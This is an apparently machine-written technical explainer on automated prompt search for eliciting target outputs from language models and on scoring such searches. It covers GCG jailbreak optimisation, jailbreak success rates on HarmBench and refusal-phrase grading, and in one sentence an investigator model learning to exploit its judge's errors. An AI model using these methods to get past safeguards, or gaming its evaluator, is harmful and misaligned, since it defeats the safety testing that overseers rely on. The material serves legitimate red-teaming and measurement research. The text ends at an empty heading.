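# Automated prompt search for rare or target outputs of language models, and how to measure its success

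## What it means to elicit an output from a model that samples

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually samples, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs. A prompt optimiser is an algorithm that searches for a prompt that makes a chosen output, called the target output, likely or at least possible. The target may be one exact string or any output that meets a description.

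Safety testers use such searches to find inputs that make a model misbehave before its users find them. *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) describes the task as a search for a string that leads the model to a bad result, and notes that a tester can confirm success from the outputs alone. Auditors want rates as well as examples, and *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures how often and how severely a specified behaviour occurs across generated scenarios. Researchers who study memorisation ask whether a model will reproduce passages of its training data, which may include phone or credit card numbers.

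### How a model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. To write a passage, the software runs the model on the text so far to get a probability for each possible next token, picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats.

The probabilities start as raw scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. A temperature T, which users can often set, divides the logits u first:

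P(token i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the effect of temperature (T) with the phrase "so long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at T = 1. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and to 0.95 at T = 0.1. At T = 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

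Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is the limit of sampling as T approaches 0, and it gives the same output every time. This makes it convenient for testing, but a greedy test can miss an output that users would see quite often under sampling. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and looked for the next 50. Greedy decoding matched the passage for 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token ranked second, so the text diverged from there. Sampling at T = 1 from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced all 50 tokens with probability 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

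### The score of a prompt

Scoring begins with a utility U, which assigns a number to each output. The utility can be graded, or it can be 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds on four-bit outputs. One of its utilities is 1 if the bits form a balanced bracket sequence, with 0 as an opening bracket and 1 as a closing one, and 0 otherwise. Another is −(f − q)², where f is the share of ones and q is the target share. With q = 0.75, the output 1101 scores 0, 1111 scores −0.0625 and 0000 scores −0.5625.

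Write z for the prompt and Y for the random output. The expected score is the mean utility over everything the model might produce:

J(z) = E[U(Y) | z] = Σ_y P(y | z) U(y)

With a 0-or-1 utility, J is the success probability p, the chance that one sample succeeds. Baker and colleagues define the search problem as finding the prompt z with the highest J within a set of allowed prompts. An optimiser could instead maximise best-of-n success, the chance that at least one of n samples succeeds.

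The allowed set of prompts in that definition affects how hard the search is. A computer can try all 64 six-bit prompts, but trying every 50-bit prompt is far harder because there are about 10^15 of them. When prompts are written in ordinary language, the allowed set also determines whether the answer is of any interest. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts for given target strings. Some training runs settled on asking the target model to repeat the string, which solves the problem as stated but teaches a tester very little.

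For an exact target string, the model itself supplies the probability. It is a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(y | z) = P(y_1 | z) × P(y_2 | z, y_1) × … × P(y_N | z, y_1 … y_{N−1})

One pass of the model over the prompt and the target gives every factor in the target's probability, so it can be computed without sampling. Li and colleagues call the task of finding a prompt that produces a specific string "string elicitation". In their other task, "rubric-based elicitation", the target is any response that meets a written criterion, such as explaining that veins look blue because they carry deoxygenated blood. A judge decides whether a response meets the criterion, and Li and colleagues use a language model as the judge.

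Too many wordings might pass for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities, so the tester has to draw outputs and have the judge mark them. This takes more work and introduces both sampling error and the judge's mistakes. One shortcut is to compute the probability of a single typical wording, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, caution that this may not reflect how likely the model is to give a useful answer in some form. Another is to have the judge score a single greedy response, as Li and colleagues do. Their rubric score therefore describes the model under greedy decoding and can differ from J under sampling.

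### A model small enough to work by hand

A model with only two tokens, 0 and 1, makes all of this concrete. It predicts a 1 with probability

(0.5 + ones so far) / (1 + tokens so far)

where the counts cover both the prompt and whatever the model has already produced. An ideal predictor follows this rule when it faces flips of a coin of unknown bias, under a particular assumption about which biases are common. Baker and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to approximate it.

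With no prompt, the probability of the continuation 1111 is

0.5/1 × 1.5/2 × 2.5/3 × 3.5/4 ≈ 0.273

The factors rise because each 1 makes the next one more likely. After a prompt of six ones the probability becomes

6.5/7 × 7.5/8 × 8.5/9 × 9.5/10 ≈ 0.781

The same prompt leaves 0000 possible but remote, at 0.5/7 × 1.5/8 × 2.5/9 × 3.5/10 ≈ 0.0013, or one sample in 768. Under this rule the order of the tokens in the prompt makes no difference, so the 64 six-bit prompts fall into seven groups:

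| Ones in the six-bit prompt | P(1111) | P(0000) | P(0011 or 0101), the balanced brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0013 | 0.781 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.452 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.239 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.239 | 0.043 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.452 | 0.012 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.781 | 0.0013 | 0.015 |
| No prompt | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.047 |

A six-bit prompt with four ones makes the output 1111 slightly less likely than no prompt does, even though most of its bits are ones. For the bracket target, the best six-bit prompt reaches a probability of 0.098, and no prompt of any length can exceed 0.125. This is because each of the two target strings has two zeros and two ones, and the best source for such strings, a fair coin, produces each with probability 1/16. A search can therefore find the best possible prompt and still leave the target improbable.

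These figures hold at T = 1. At T = 0.5, six ones give 1111 a probability of 0.984 and 0000 a probability of about 0.000009. Under greedy decoding, the two probabilities are 1 and 0. A success probability depends on both the prompt and the decoding settings, so a reported value is ambiguous without those settings.

In the counting model, the best prompt for 1111 is also the obvious one. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where the best prompt is less obvious. It uses an ideal predictor for flips of one of two coins, which land heads 20% and 70% of the time. An exhaustive search found that the best prompt for making it predict flips of the 70% coin is all heads, rather than the 70% heads that intuition suggests, because all heads rules out the other coin fastest. After seven heads in ten flips, the predictor's weight on the 20% coin is still about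 0.3%, compared with about 0.0004% after ten heads in ten. Working this out requires knowledge of the training data, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial model.

### Three sources of randomness

Because the model samples its outputs, repeated tests of the same prompt can give different results. For example, a prompt of six ones produces the target 1111 with probability 0.781. If each test draws ten samples, the prompt will succeed six to nine times in about 87% of tests, all ten times in about 8%, and five or fewer times in the remaining 5%.

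The optimiser's seed, the number that fixes its random choices, affects which prompt the search ends on. Suppose an optimiser draws ten six-bit prompts at random and keeps the one with the highest p for 1111. About 15% of seeds lead to the prompt with six ones, 54% to a prompt with five, where p is 0.452, and nearly all the rest to one with four, where p is 0.239. Baker and colleagues started GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a standard method for this kind of search, from random bits in their tests, and they ran every setting with ten seeds for each method.

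Results also depend on the choice of targets. The best any six-bit prompt can achieve is 0.781 for 0000 and 1111, but no more than 0.080 for each of the other fourteen four-bit strings. An average over five randomly chosen targets will therefore depend heavily on whether one of the two easy strings is among them. The same is true, though harder to see, of any target family, a group of targets that the experimenter builds by one rule.

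Measuring one source of variation more thoroughly does not reduce the uncertainty from the others. Drawing a thousand samples from one prompt does not show what the next seed would find, and running a hundred seeds on one target does not show how well the search would work on the next. An experimenter can sometimes remove a source altogether. Baker and colleagues computed J exactly by enumerating all 16 outputs, so only the seeds and the targets still varied.

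### Two senses of "rare"

An output can be rare for a single prompt, meaning that the model seldom produces it when sampled repeatedly on that prompt. For example, the continuation 0000 after six ones has a probability of 0.0013. An output can also be rare across a population of prompts, because few of the prompts people write lead to it, even if those few always do.

The counting model can also show this if it decodes greedily, with ties going to 0, on six-bit prompts in which each bit is 1 with probability 0.1. It then outputs 1111 when the prompt has four or more ones, which happens with probability 0.0013, and 0000 otherwise. This probability is the same as before to two digits, but the risk is spread differently across users. When an output is rare given one prompt, every user of that prompt has a small chance of getting it on each attempt. In the greedy example, most users never get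 1111, while a few get it every time.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the prompt fixed and estimate the probability of a failure across the model's possible continuations. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study rarity over a population of inputs, as the chance that an input drawn from a given distribution makes a chosen token the model's top prediction. Prompt search alone estimates neither probability. As Yang and colleagues observe, finding an input that elicits a failure does not show how often the failure occurs. For example, the prompt of six ones elicits 1111 with probability 0.781 when the model samples, but the prompt itself comes up only once in a million prompts in the population just described.

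Jones and colleagues treat both kinds of variation together. Each query has its own probability of producing the behaviour, and the queries themselves come from a distribution. They summarise the risk over n queries in three ways:

- Worst-query risk is the highest such probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once: 1 − Π(1 − p_i).

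Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 1,000 queries has a 0.001 probability of eliciting the behaviour, the worst-query risk is 0.001 and the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. This difference matters at scale because evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A prompt optimiser maximises something close to worst-query risk, but it can also search outside the query population, using prompts that no user would ever write.

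## How automated search finds a prompt

GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^94 different 20-token prompts, so an optimiser can test only a tiny share of them. Most optimisers start from a random or meaningless prompt and improve it through small changes. They differ in how they choose the changes and in how much access to the model they need.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG to test safety training, but the method works for any target string. It searches for a prompt z that minimises the token-forcing loss on the target y:

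L(z) = −log P(y | z) = −Σ_i log P(y_i | z, y_1 … y_{i−1})

A loss of 0 means the target is certain, 0.69 means a probability of 50%, and 3 means about 5%. Some software reports the average loss per token instead of the total, which can mislead. For example, an average of 0.1 over a 16-token target is a total of 1.6, or a probability of 20%.

The ideal step would try every single-token swap and keep the best one. For a 20-token prompt that means about a million runs of the model per step, so GCG uses the gradient to narrow the choice. A model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token that holds 1 for the token present and 0 everywhere else. A forward pass runs the model and gives the loss. A backward pass then gives the slope of the loss with respect to every entry in those lists. If token a now stands at some position, the estimated effect of putting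 token b there is

ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂e_b − ∂L/∂e_a

where e_a and e_b are the entries for the two tokens. Each step of GCG then runs as follows:

1. Compute the slopes for every token at every position of the current prompt.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative slopes.
3. Make B copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
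4. Run the model on all B copies to get their exact losses.
5. Make the copy with the lowest loss the current prompt and start again.

Zou and colleagues used k = 256, B = 512 and 20 tokens. The shortlists then hold 5,120 swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them. The published algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps. Their comparisons used 500 steps, so one run computed 256,000 exact losses. A tester who needs only one success can stop as soon as the model produces the target.

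### One step by hand

The counting model from the previous section is small enough to show a full step. Take the prompt 010010 and the target 0011. With two ones and four zeros in the prompt,

P(0011) = 4.5/7 × 5.5/8 × 2.5/9 × 3.5/10 ≈ 0.0430

and the loss is 3.147. As one-hot vectors, 0 is (1, 0) and 1 is (0, 1). The model's formula also accepts a blend such as (0.9, 0.1), which counts as nine-tenths of a zero and one-tenth of a one, so the loss has a slope. Moving weight from 0 to 1 at any position changes the loss at a rate of

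1/4.5 + 1/5.5 − 1/2.5 − 1/3.5 ≈ −0.282

With k = 1, the shortlist at every position therefore contains only the token 1. Suppose B = 3 and the random draw picks positions 1, 2 and 4. The copies are 110010, 010010 (unchanged, because position 2 already holds a 1) and 010110, with exact losses of 3.011, 3.147 and 3.011. GCG keeps one of the two copies tied for the lowest loss, say 110010, and P(0011) rises to 0.0492.

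The slope predicted that the loss would fall by 0.282, but it fell by 0.136. The slope is accurate only for very small moves away from the current token, and the loss curves between that token and its replacement. The next step shows why GCG needs the exact losses. The best six-bit prompts for this target have three ones and three zeros. The slope there is zero, so the gradient predicts that no swap will change the loss, but every swap raises it back to 3.147. GCG as published moves to the best copy in the batch even when the current prompt is better, so it can leave the optimum. Testers should therefore save the best prompt of the whole run as well as the last one.

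Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* that GCG still works with an inaccurate gradient. They replaced the true gradient with a linear estimate that takes less compute, and kept the exact scoring of candidates. They tested this on HarmBench, a set of requests that models should refuse. On Qwen2.5-3B, GCG succeeded on 50.9% of prompts with the estimate and 49.4% with the true gradient. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 19.4% and 17.2%. They also tested a method that adjusts the model's input vectors by gradient alone, with no exact scoring of candidates. With that method, using the estimate cut success from 72.1% to 18.7% over ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B. These results don't show whether GCG would work as well with a random shortlist, because the random baseline drew one suffix per prompt and did no search.

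### Where GCG came from

Before today's chatbots existed, *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the slope formula to find single-character changes that fool a text classifier. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto moved one classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech". HotFlip ranked the changes by the formula's estimate instead of running a forward pass for every possible change.

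*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses the gradient to shortlist tokens for one position in the prompt, then adds an exact check by running the model with each one. It was designed to find out what a model knows, for instance by having it fill in a blank after a film review. With the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

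*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) presents ARCA, which goes through the token positions in order and changes tokens in both the prompt and the output. It looks for a prompt that makes the model produce an output with a specified property. This is useful when a tester can describe an unwanted output but doesn't know its exact wording.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in drawing candidates from all positions at each step, instead of from just one. With the same batch size and shortlist length, Zou and colleagues got exact matches for 88% of 100 target strings on Vicuna-7B with GCG, against 25% with AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. One likely reason is that AutoPrompt wastes a whole batch whenever the chosen position has no useful swap.

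### Blending tokens

Continuous relaxation drops the requirement that each position hold a real token. The optimiser adjusts a blend of tokens by ordinary gradient descent and converts the result into real tokens, either at the end or along the way. Like GCG, it needs the model's weights. Three versions are common:

- GBDA adds random noise to the blend weights in a way that pushes each position towards a single token.
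- Projected gradient descent takes a gradient step and then moves the weights back to the nearest valid blend, one with no negative weights and a total of 1.
- PEZ, from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keeps a continuous prompt in the background. As Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, sets out, each step rounds that prompt to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient there and applies it to the continuous version.

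The conversion to real tokens is the weak point. In the counting model, weights of (0.5, 0.5) at all six positions don't form a real prompt, but they count as three ones and so give 0011 the best possible probability, 0.0492. If the software then rounds each position to its heavier token, with ties going to 0, the prompt becomes 000000 and the probability drops to 0.0073.

In the tests by Zou and colleagues, neither GBDA nor PEZ produced a single exact match, even with 16 random starts per target. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents SODA, a later method based on the same idea, which checks the rounded prompt after every step and restarts from time to time. SODA did much better, but on a different task, which was to recover the exact input behind a given output. On a model with 33 million parameters, it recovered 79.5% of random inputs of one to ten tokens,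 about four times as many as the next-best method in a comparison that included GCG and PEZ. For this, SODA used the model's full scores for every possible next token, which give a search much more guidance than a target string alone. With only the output text, it recovered at most about 17% of inputs of one to three tokens, compared with 94% or more with the full scores.

### Searching without gradients

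Companies that sell online access to a model seldom provide gradients. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which presents a software library for running and comparing prompt optimisers, lists several methods that need only a score. Random search changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that improve the score. Genetic algorithms keep a population of prompts and combine and mutate the better ones. Other methods run the search on an open model and try the resulting prompts on the closed one. A language model can also propose prompts, see their scores and try again, although Ben-Tov and Sharif note that this search is limited to prompts the proposing model would write. Some researchers now have AI agents design the optimisers.

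These methods have modest requirements but need more trials. Suppose 1,000 of the million possible swaps would improve a 20-token prompt. Random search then needs about 1,000 trials to find one. If GCG's shortlists of 5,120 swaps contain half of the useful ones, GCG needs about ten trials.

The search becomes even harder if the interface returns only text and the utility is 0 or 1. At a success probability of 0.001, a test of 100 samples shows no successes about 90% of the time. A swap that doubles the probability still shows none about 82% of the time, so the optimiser rarely detects the improvement. A graded utility helps because it can separate a near miss from a complete failure.

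### Sampling prompts instead of optimising one

GCG tends to end on strings that no person would write. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, attribute this to the objective, which rewards a prompt for producing the answer and gives no weight to whether the prompt is plausible text. They bring plausibility in through Bayes' rule:

P(z | y) ∝ P(y | z) × P(z)

Here P(z) is the probability that the model assigns to the prompt. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm draws samples from the distribution proportional to P(y | z) × P(z), rather than searching for the single best z. At each step it proposes a small edit: a replacement 60% of the time, an insertion 20% and a deletion 20%. It accepts or rejects the edit by a rule that compares the old and new values of P(y | z) × P(z) and corrects for how likely the proposal was in each direction. The rule sometimes accepts edits that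 lower this value. Over a long run, the algorithm visits each prompt in proportion to its probability under the distribution. The sampler starts from a question written by a second model, which was trained on reversed text so that it works backwards from an answer.

The test used 371 trivia questions and a small Llama model. GCG's prompts generally made the answer more probable than the original question did, but they were gibberish. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", the sampler found "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". A language model judge rated the sampler's question the most plausible of four in 329 of 371 cases. However, the comparison favored the sampler because the other three methods started from random tokens. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues gave all the methods the same better starting point, GCG with a fluency term in its loss came close to the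 sampler on both fluency and the probability of the answer.

A sampler is also a poor way to find the prompt most likely to succeed. In the counting model with the target 1111, the best prompt is 111111, which has a success probability of 0.781. If all 64 six-bit prompts are treated as equally plausible, the sampler returns 111111 only 8% of the time. It returns a prompt with four ones 36% of the time because there are fifteen of them. Raising P(y | z) to the fourth power would increase the best prompt's share to 55% but reduce variety. A tester who wants to see the range of prompts that lead to an output may prefer the original sampler.

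### Training a model to write the prompts

All the methods described so far start a new search for every target. Li and colleagues instead trained an investigator, a language model that takes a target string and writes a prompt to elicit it. Training the investigator takes a lot of compute, but it can then handle new targets without a separate search for each. The method requires the probability that the target model assigns to a given string, but not the target model's gradients.

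The training objective has three parts:

mean log P(y | z) + β₁ × diversity − β₂ × unnaturalness

Diversity is the entropy of the investigator's prompts for a given target, which measures how varied they are. Unnaturalness is the average of −log P(z), so it is high for gibberish. Li and colleagues include diversity so that the investigator does not only ask the target model to repeat the string. For the target "over the lazy dog", for example, "The quick brown fox jumps" also works. They penalize unnaturalness because gibberish prompts are easy to detect and block. When β₁ and β₂ both equal 1, the ideal investigator draws prompts from the same distribution as BayesPrompt.

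Training has three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning uses the fact that it is easy to run a model forwards. Li and colleagues took a million passages of web text, had Llama-3.1 8B continue each one, and trained the investigator to predict the passage from the continuation.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. For each of 25,000 targets, the investigator wrote several prompts, and in each pair the better prompt was the one that made the target more probable.
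3. The Frank–Wolfe stage repeats the preference training with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds would have written, which forces each round to find a new strategy. The final investigator is a mixture of all the rounds.

To test the result, Li and colleagues had the target model continue 4,096 new web passages of 64 tokens each, then asked the investigator for prompts that would bring back the continuations. The baselines were the investigator after fine-tuning alone and after one round of preference training. Log-probabilities closer to zero are better:

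| Investigator | Mean log-probability of the target | Best of the sampled prompts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of all rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

One round of preference training produced the best prompts on average, but they were less than half as diverse as those from fine-tuning alone. The mixture's prompts were worse on average, but its best prompt for each target beat the best from every other version. Diversity is therefore useful to a tester who can try many prompts and keep the best one, even if the tester has no interest in the strategies themselves.

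Li and colleagues also ran the investigator on 574 strings that safety training discourages. After preference training, the best of 25 prompts made the model reproduce the string exactly, under greedy decoding, in 98.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% after fine-tuning alone. They cite GCG's 57% but warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, because GCG's comes from Llama 2 and a different selection of strings. The example prompts they print contain an instruction to repeat the string, so the 98.8% may largely measure how readily the model copies text.

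When a written criterion defines the target, the investigator first writes a response that would meet the criterion, then a prompt that would produce that response. On prompts like those in its training data, this two-step method scored better than training on the judge's verdict directly (−0.70 against −1.13, as log-probabilities) and slightly better than the original prompts (−0.77). In a test on 3,600 common misconceptions, at least one of 25 prompts elicited the misconception in 81.7% of cases after fine-tuning alone and in 85.2% with the full mixture. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds raised this to 93%, a larger gain than the extra training gave.

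Too many iterations of preference training turned the investigator's prompts into gibberish and sharply lowered the scores. When the reward comes from a language model judge, the investigator can also learn to exploit the judge's errors, as Li and colleagues report happened in some of their results.

### A low loss is not yet a success

A tester often cares about a behaviour that many different outputs would show, while the token-forcing loss covers only one of them. In the counting model, let the behaviour be "at least two ones in four bits" and let the optimiser work on the single wording 0011:

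| Six-bit prompt | Loss on 0011 | Probability of at least two ones |
|---|---|---|
| Three ones | 3.01 | 65% |
| Six ones | 4.93 | 99% |

The optimiser would choose the prompt with three ones, which has the lower loss and is much worse at producing the behaviour.

For requests that a model should refuse, Zou and colleagues used the opening of a compliant reply as the target, expecting that a model that began this way would usually continue. They made the opening repeat the request, because a prompt can produce a shorter target without getting the model to comply. If the target is just the word "sure", for example, a prompt can succeed by adding "Nevermind, tell me a joke". Success rates for exact strings and for behaviours can differ widely. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 88% of exact strings and AutoPrompt on 25%, but their rates for behaviours were 99% and 95%. When the prompts were tried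 on models outside the search, success rose during the first half of the run and then declined, while the loss on the original models kept falling.

A low loss does not guarantee that greedy decoding will produce the exact target string. Suppose one prompt gives the three tokens of a target probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, and another token has a probability of 0.5 at the third position. The target's probability is 0.324, but greedy decoding never produces it. A second prompt gives each target token a probability of 0.6. The target's probability is then only 0.216, but greedy decoding produces it every time. For greedy decoding, Skapars and colleagues use a different objective, which adds up how far each target token's probability falls below that of the most probable token. This sum is 0.1 for the first prompt and 0 for the second.

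The grading rule can widen the gap. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the output contains none of 29 listed phrases, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "Hello!". This rule would count a page of nonsense as a success, but not a fully compliant answer that includes the word "illegal".

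Akar used GCG to search for suffixes that reproduce a chosen pattern of activity inside the model, rather than a target string. The suffixes for answering in German, which is easy to check, worked almost perfectly. He graded the suffixes for not refusing in two ways. They did well when graded against a list of refusal phrases, but only partly succeeded under a stricter classifier that checks whether the model complied. Akar also graded the published outputs of an earlier, similar method with his own classifier and got substantially lower success rates than the original paper had reported.

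## Choosing the score: expected probability or best sample

The tester's choice of score affects which prompt an optimiser finds and how good that prompt looks. A prompt that succeeds once in 100 samples looks like a nearly complete failure when scored by the average of its samples, but quite good when scored by the best of the 100.

### Four scores for one prompt

Let Y_1 … Y_n be independent samples from a prompt z. Testers commonly use four scores:

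- The expected score J(z) equals the success probability p when the utility is 0 or 1.
- Greedy success is 1 if the greedy output is a success and 0 otherwise.
- Best-of-n success is the chance that at least one of the n samples succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^n.
- Expected maximum utility is the mean of the highest utility among the n samples, M_n(z) = E[max(U(Y_1), …, U(Y_n))].

Research on code generation has other names for two of these scores. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) calls best-of-n success pass@k and expected maximum utility max@k, where k is the number of samples. When n = 1, the expected maximum equals J. When utility is always 0 or 1, the expected maximum equals best-of-n success, because the maximum is 1 exactly when at least one sample succeeds.

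The four scores can differ widely. In the counting model, the best six-bit prompts for the bracket target have three ones. Their expected score is 0.098, their best-of-10 success is 0.645 and their best-of-50 success is 0.994. Their greedy success is 0, because greedy decoding in this model produces only 0000 or 1111. A greedy test would score all 64 prompts 0, which would give an optimiser no basis for choosing between them.

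The formula for best-of-n success assumes a fixed prompt and independent samples. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) that it may not apply to methods that adapt each attempt to the results of earlier ones.

### What "best" can mean in a results table

The words "best" and "max" can refer to four different things:

- The direction of optimisation. Baker and colleagues caption one table "max convention; higher better". Each entry is the mean of J over ten seeds, so the caption only tells the reader that larger numbers are better.
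- The best sample, meaning the highest utility among several outputs of one prompt.
- The best prompt visited, meaning the highest-scoring prompt that the optimiser tried during a run.
- The best seed, meaning the most successful of several runs.

The simple optimiser from the first section, which draws ten six-bit prompts at random and keeps the best one for the target 1111, shows how much the meaning matters:

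| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| p of a random prompt, averaged over all 64 | 0.157 |
| p of the best prompt visited, averaged over seeds | 0.431 |
| p of the best prompt visited by the best of ten seeds | 0.781 (in 79% of repetitions) |
| Best-of-10 success of the best prompt visited, averaged over seeds | 0.975 |

An experimenter could honestly label any of the last three figures "best".

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found two published studies that define "Top-1" differently. In one, it is the share of requests on which at least one of several prompts works, and in the other, it is the success rate of the single best prompt template across all requests. If one template works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

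Some benchmarks avoid the problem by reporting more than one rate. *DecisionRobust* (2026), which tests models that make choices and classifications, reports both the share of inputs for which at least one altered version causes an error and the share of all altered versions that cause one. In the example with two templates, these figures would be 100% and 50%.

### When the scores put prompts in a different order

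With one target and a 0-or-1 utility, the expected score is p, the probability that a single sample hits the target, and best-of-n success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Both rise with p, so they always rank two prompts the same way, and an optimiser can maximise p and ignore n. A large n can still make two prompts hard to tell apart. For example, best-of-50 success is above 0.99 for both p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. Greedy success is less dependable because it can rank the prompt with the lower p higher, as in the previous section's three-token example.

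The order can change once the score is an average over several targets. Suppose method A succeeds with probability 0.5 on half of the targets and never on the rest, while method B succeeds with probability 0.05 on every target:

| Samples per target | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.994 |

Method A scores five times as high as Method B with one sample, but B overtakes it at 14 samples. More samples cannot help A on targets where its success probability is zero.

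Best-of-n success rises steeply when p is small and then flattens. This makes it a concave function of p, so by Jensen's inequality, if two methods have the same mean p, the one whose p is more even across targets has the higher best-of-n success. For example, a method with p = 0.5 on every target and a method with p = 1 on half of the targets and 0 on the rest both have a mean p of 0.5, but their best-of-10 scores are 0.999 and 0.5.

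Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives a real example from reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. Before training, a model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. If these rates are the true probabilities, training raised the model's average success rate per attempt from 11% to 41%, but cut its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 50 attempts from nearly 100% to 50%.

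Whole benchmarks can show the same pattern. Bagirov and colleagues trained a model on programming problems, rewarding it for the share of tests its program passed. Its success rate rose from 21.1% to 25.7% with one sample but fell from 54.1% to 51.6% with 128. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of generating prompts. A method that makes random changes to the text of a request did worse than the other method, ADV-LLM, with one attempt, but did better by 15 attempts.

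Feng and colleagues model the targets' success probabilities as draws from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The share of targets still unsolved after N attempts then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α). A small α means that many targets have success probabilities near zero. Making ten times as many attempts divides the unsolved share by about 2.5 if α = 0.4 and by about 6.3 if α = 0.8.

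Some crossings that appear in graphs are not real. Yang compared nine publicly available trained models with their untrained versions, looking for any that were clearly ahead at some number of samples and clearly behind at a larger one. At the usual limits on output length, only one narrowly met this standard, and it failed after a correction for the number of tests. The length limit could also determine whether a crossing appeared. For one pair of models, the same 1,000 prompts showed no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens and a statistically supported one at 32,000. The lower limit had cut off 30.6% of the untrained model's answers but only 12.2% of the trained model's.

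### Graded utilities can reverse the order for a single target

If utilities are graded, the expected score and the expected best-sample score can rank two prompts differently, even with just one target. Suppose one prompt always produces an output worth 0.6, while another has a 5% chance of producing an output worth 1.0 and otherwise produces one worth 0.1. Their expected scores are 0.6 and 0.145. With 50 samples, the expected maximum is still 0.6 for the first but 0.93 for the second. The second prompt has the higher expected maximum from 16 samples onward.

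The same thing happens in the counting model with the utility −(f − 0.75)², which is highest when three of the four output bits are ones:

| Six-bit prompt | Chance of exactly three ones | Expected score | Expected maximum of five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ones | 16% | −0.055 | −0.025 |
| Five ones | 32% | −0.059 | −0.009 |

The prompt with six ones has the highest expected score of all 64 prompts, although it is only half as likely as the prompt with five ones to produce a perfect output. It usually produces the near miss 1111, while the prompt with five ones more often produces outputs with one 1 or none, which lower its mean. Those outputs hardly matter when only the best of five samples counts, and the prompt with five ones already has the higher expected best score with two samples. Even in this tiny model, an optimiser that maximises J returns the wrong prompt for a user who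 can draw two samples and keep the better one.

### Sampling compared with further optimisation

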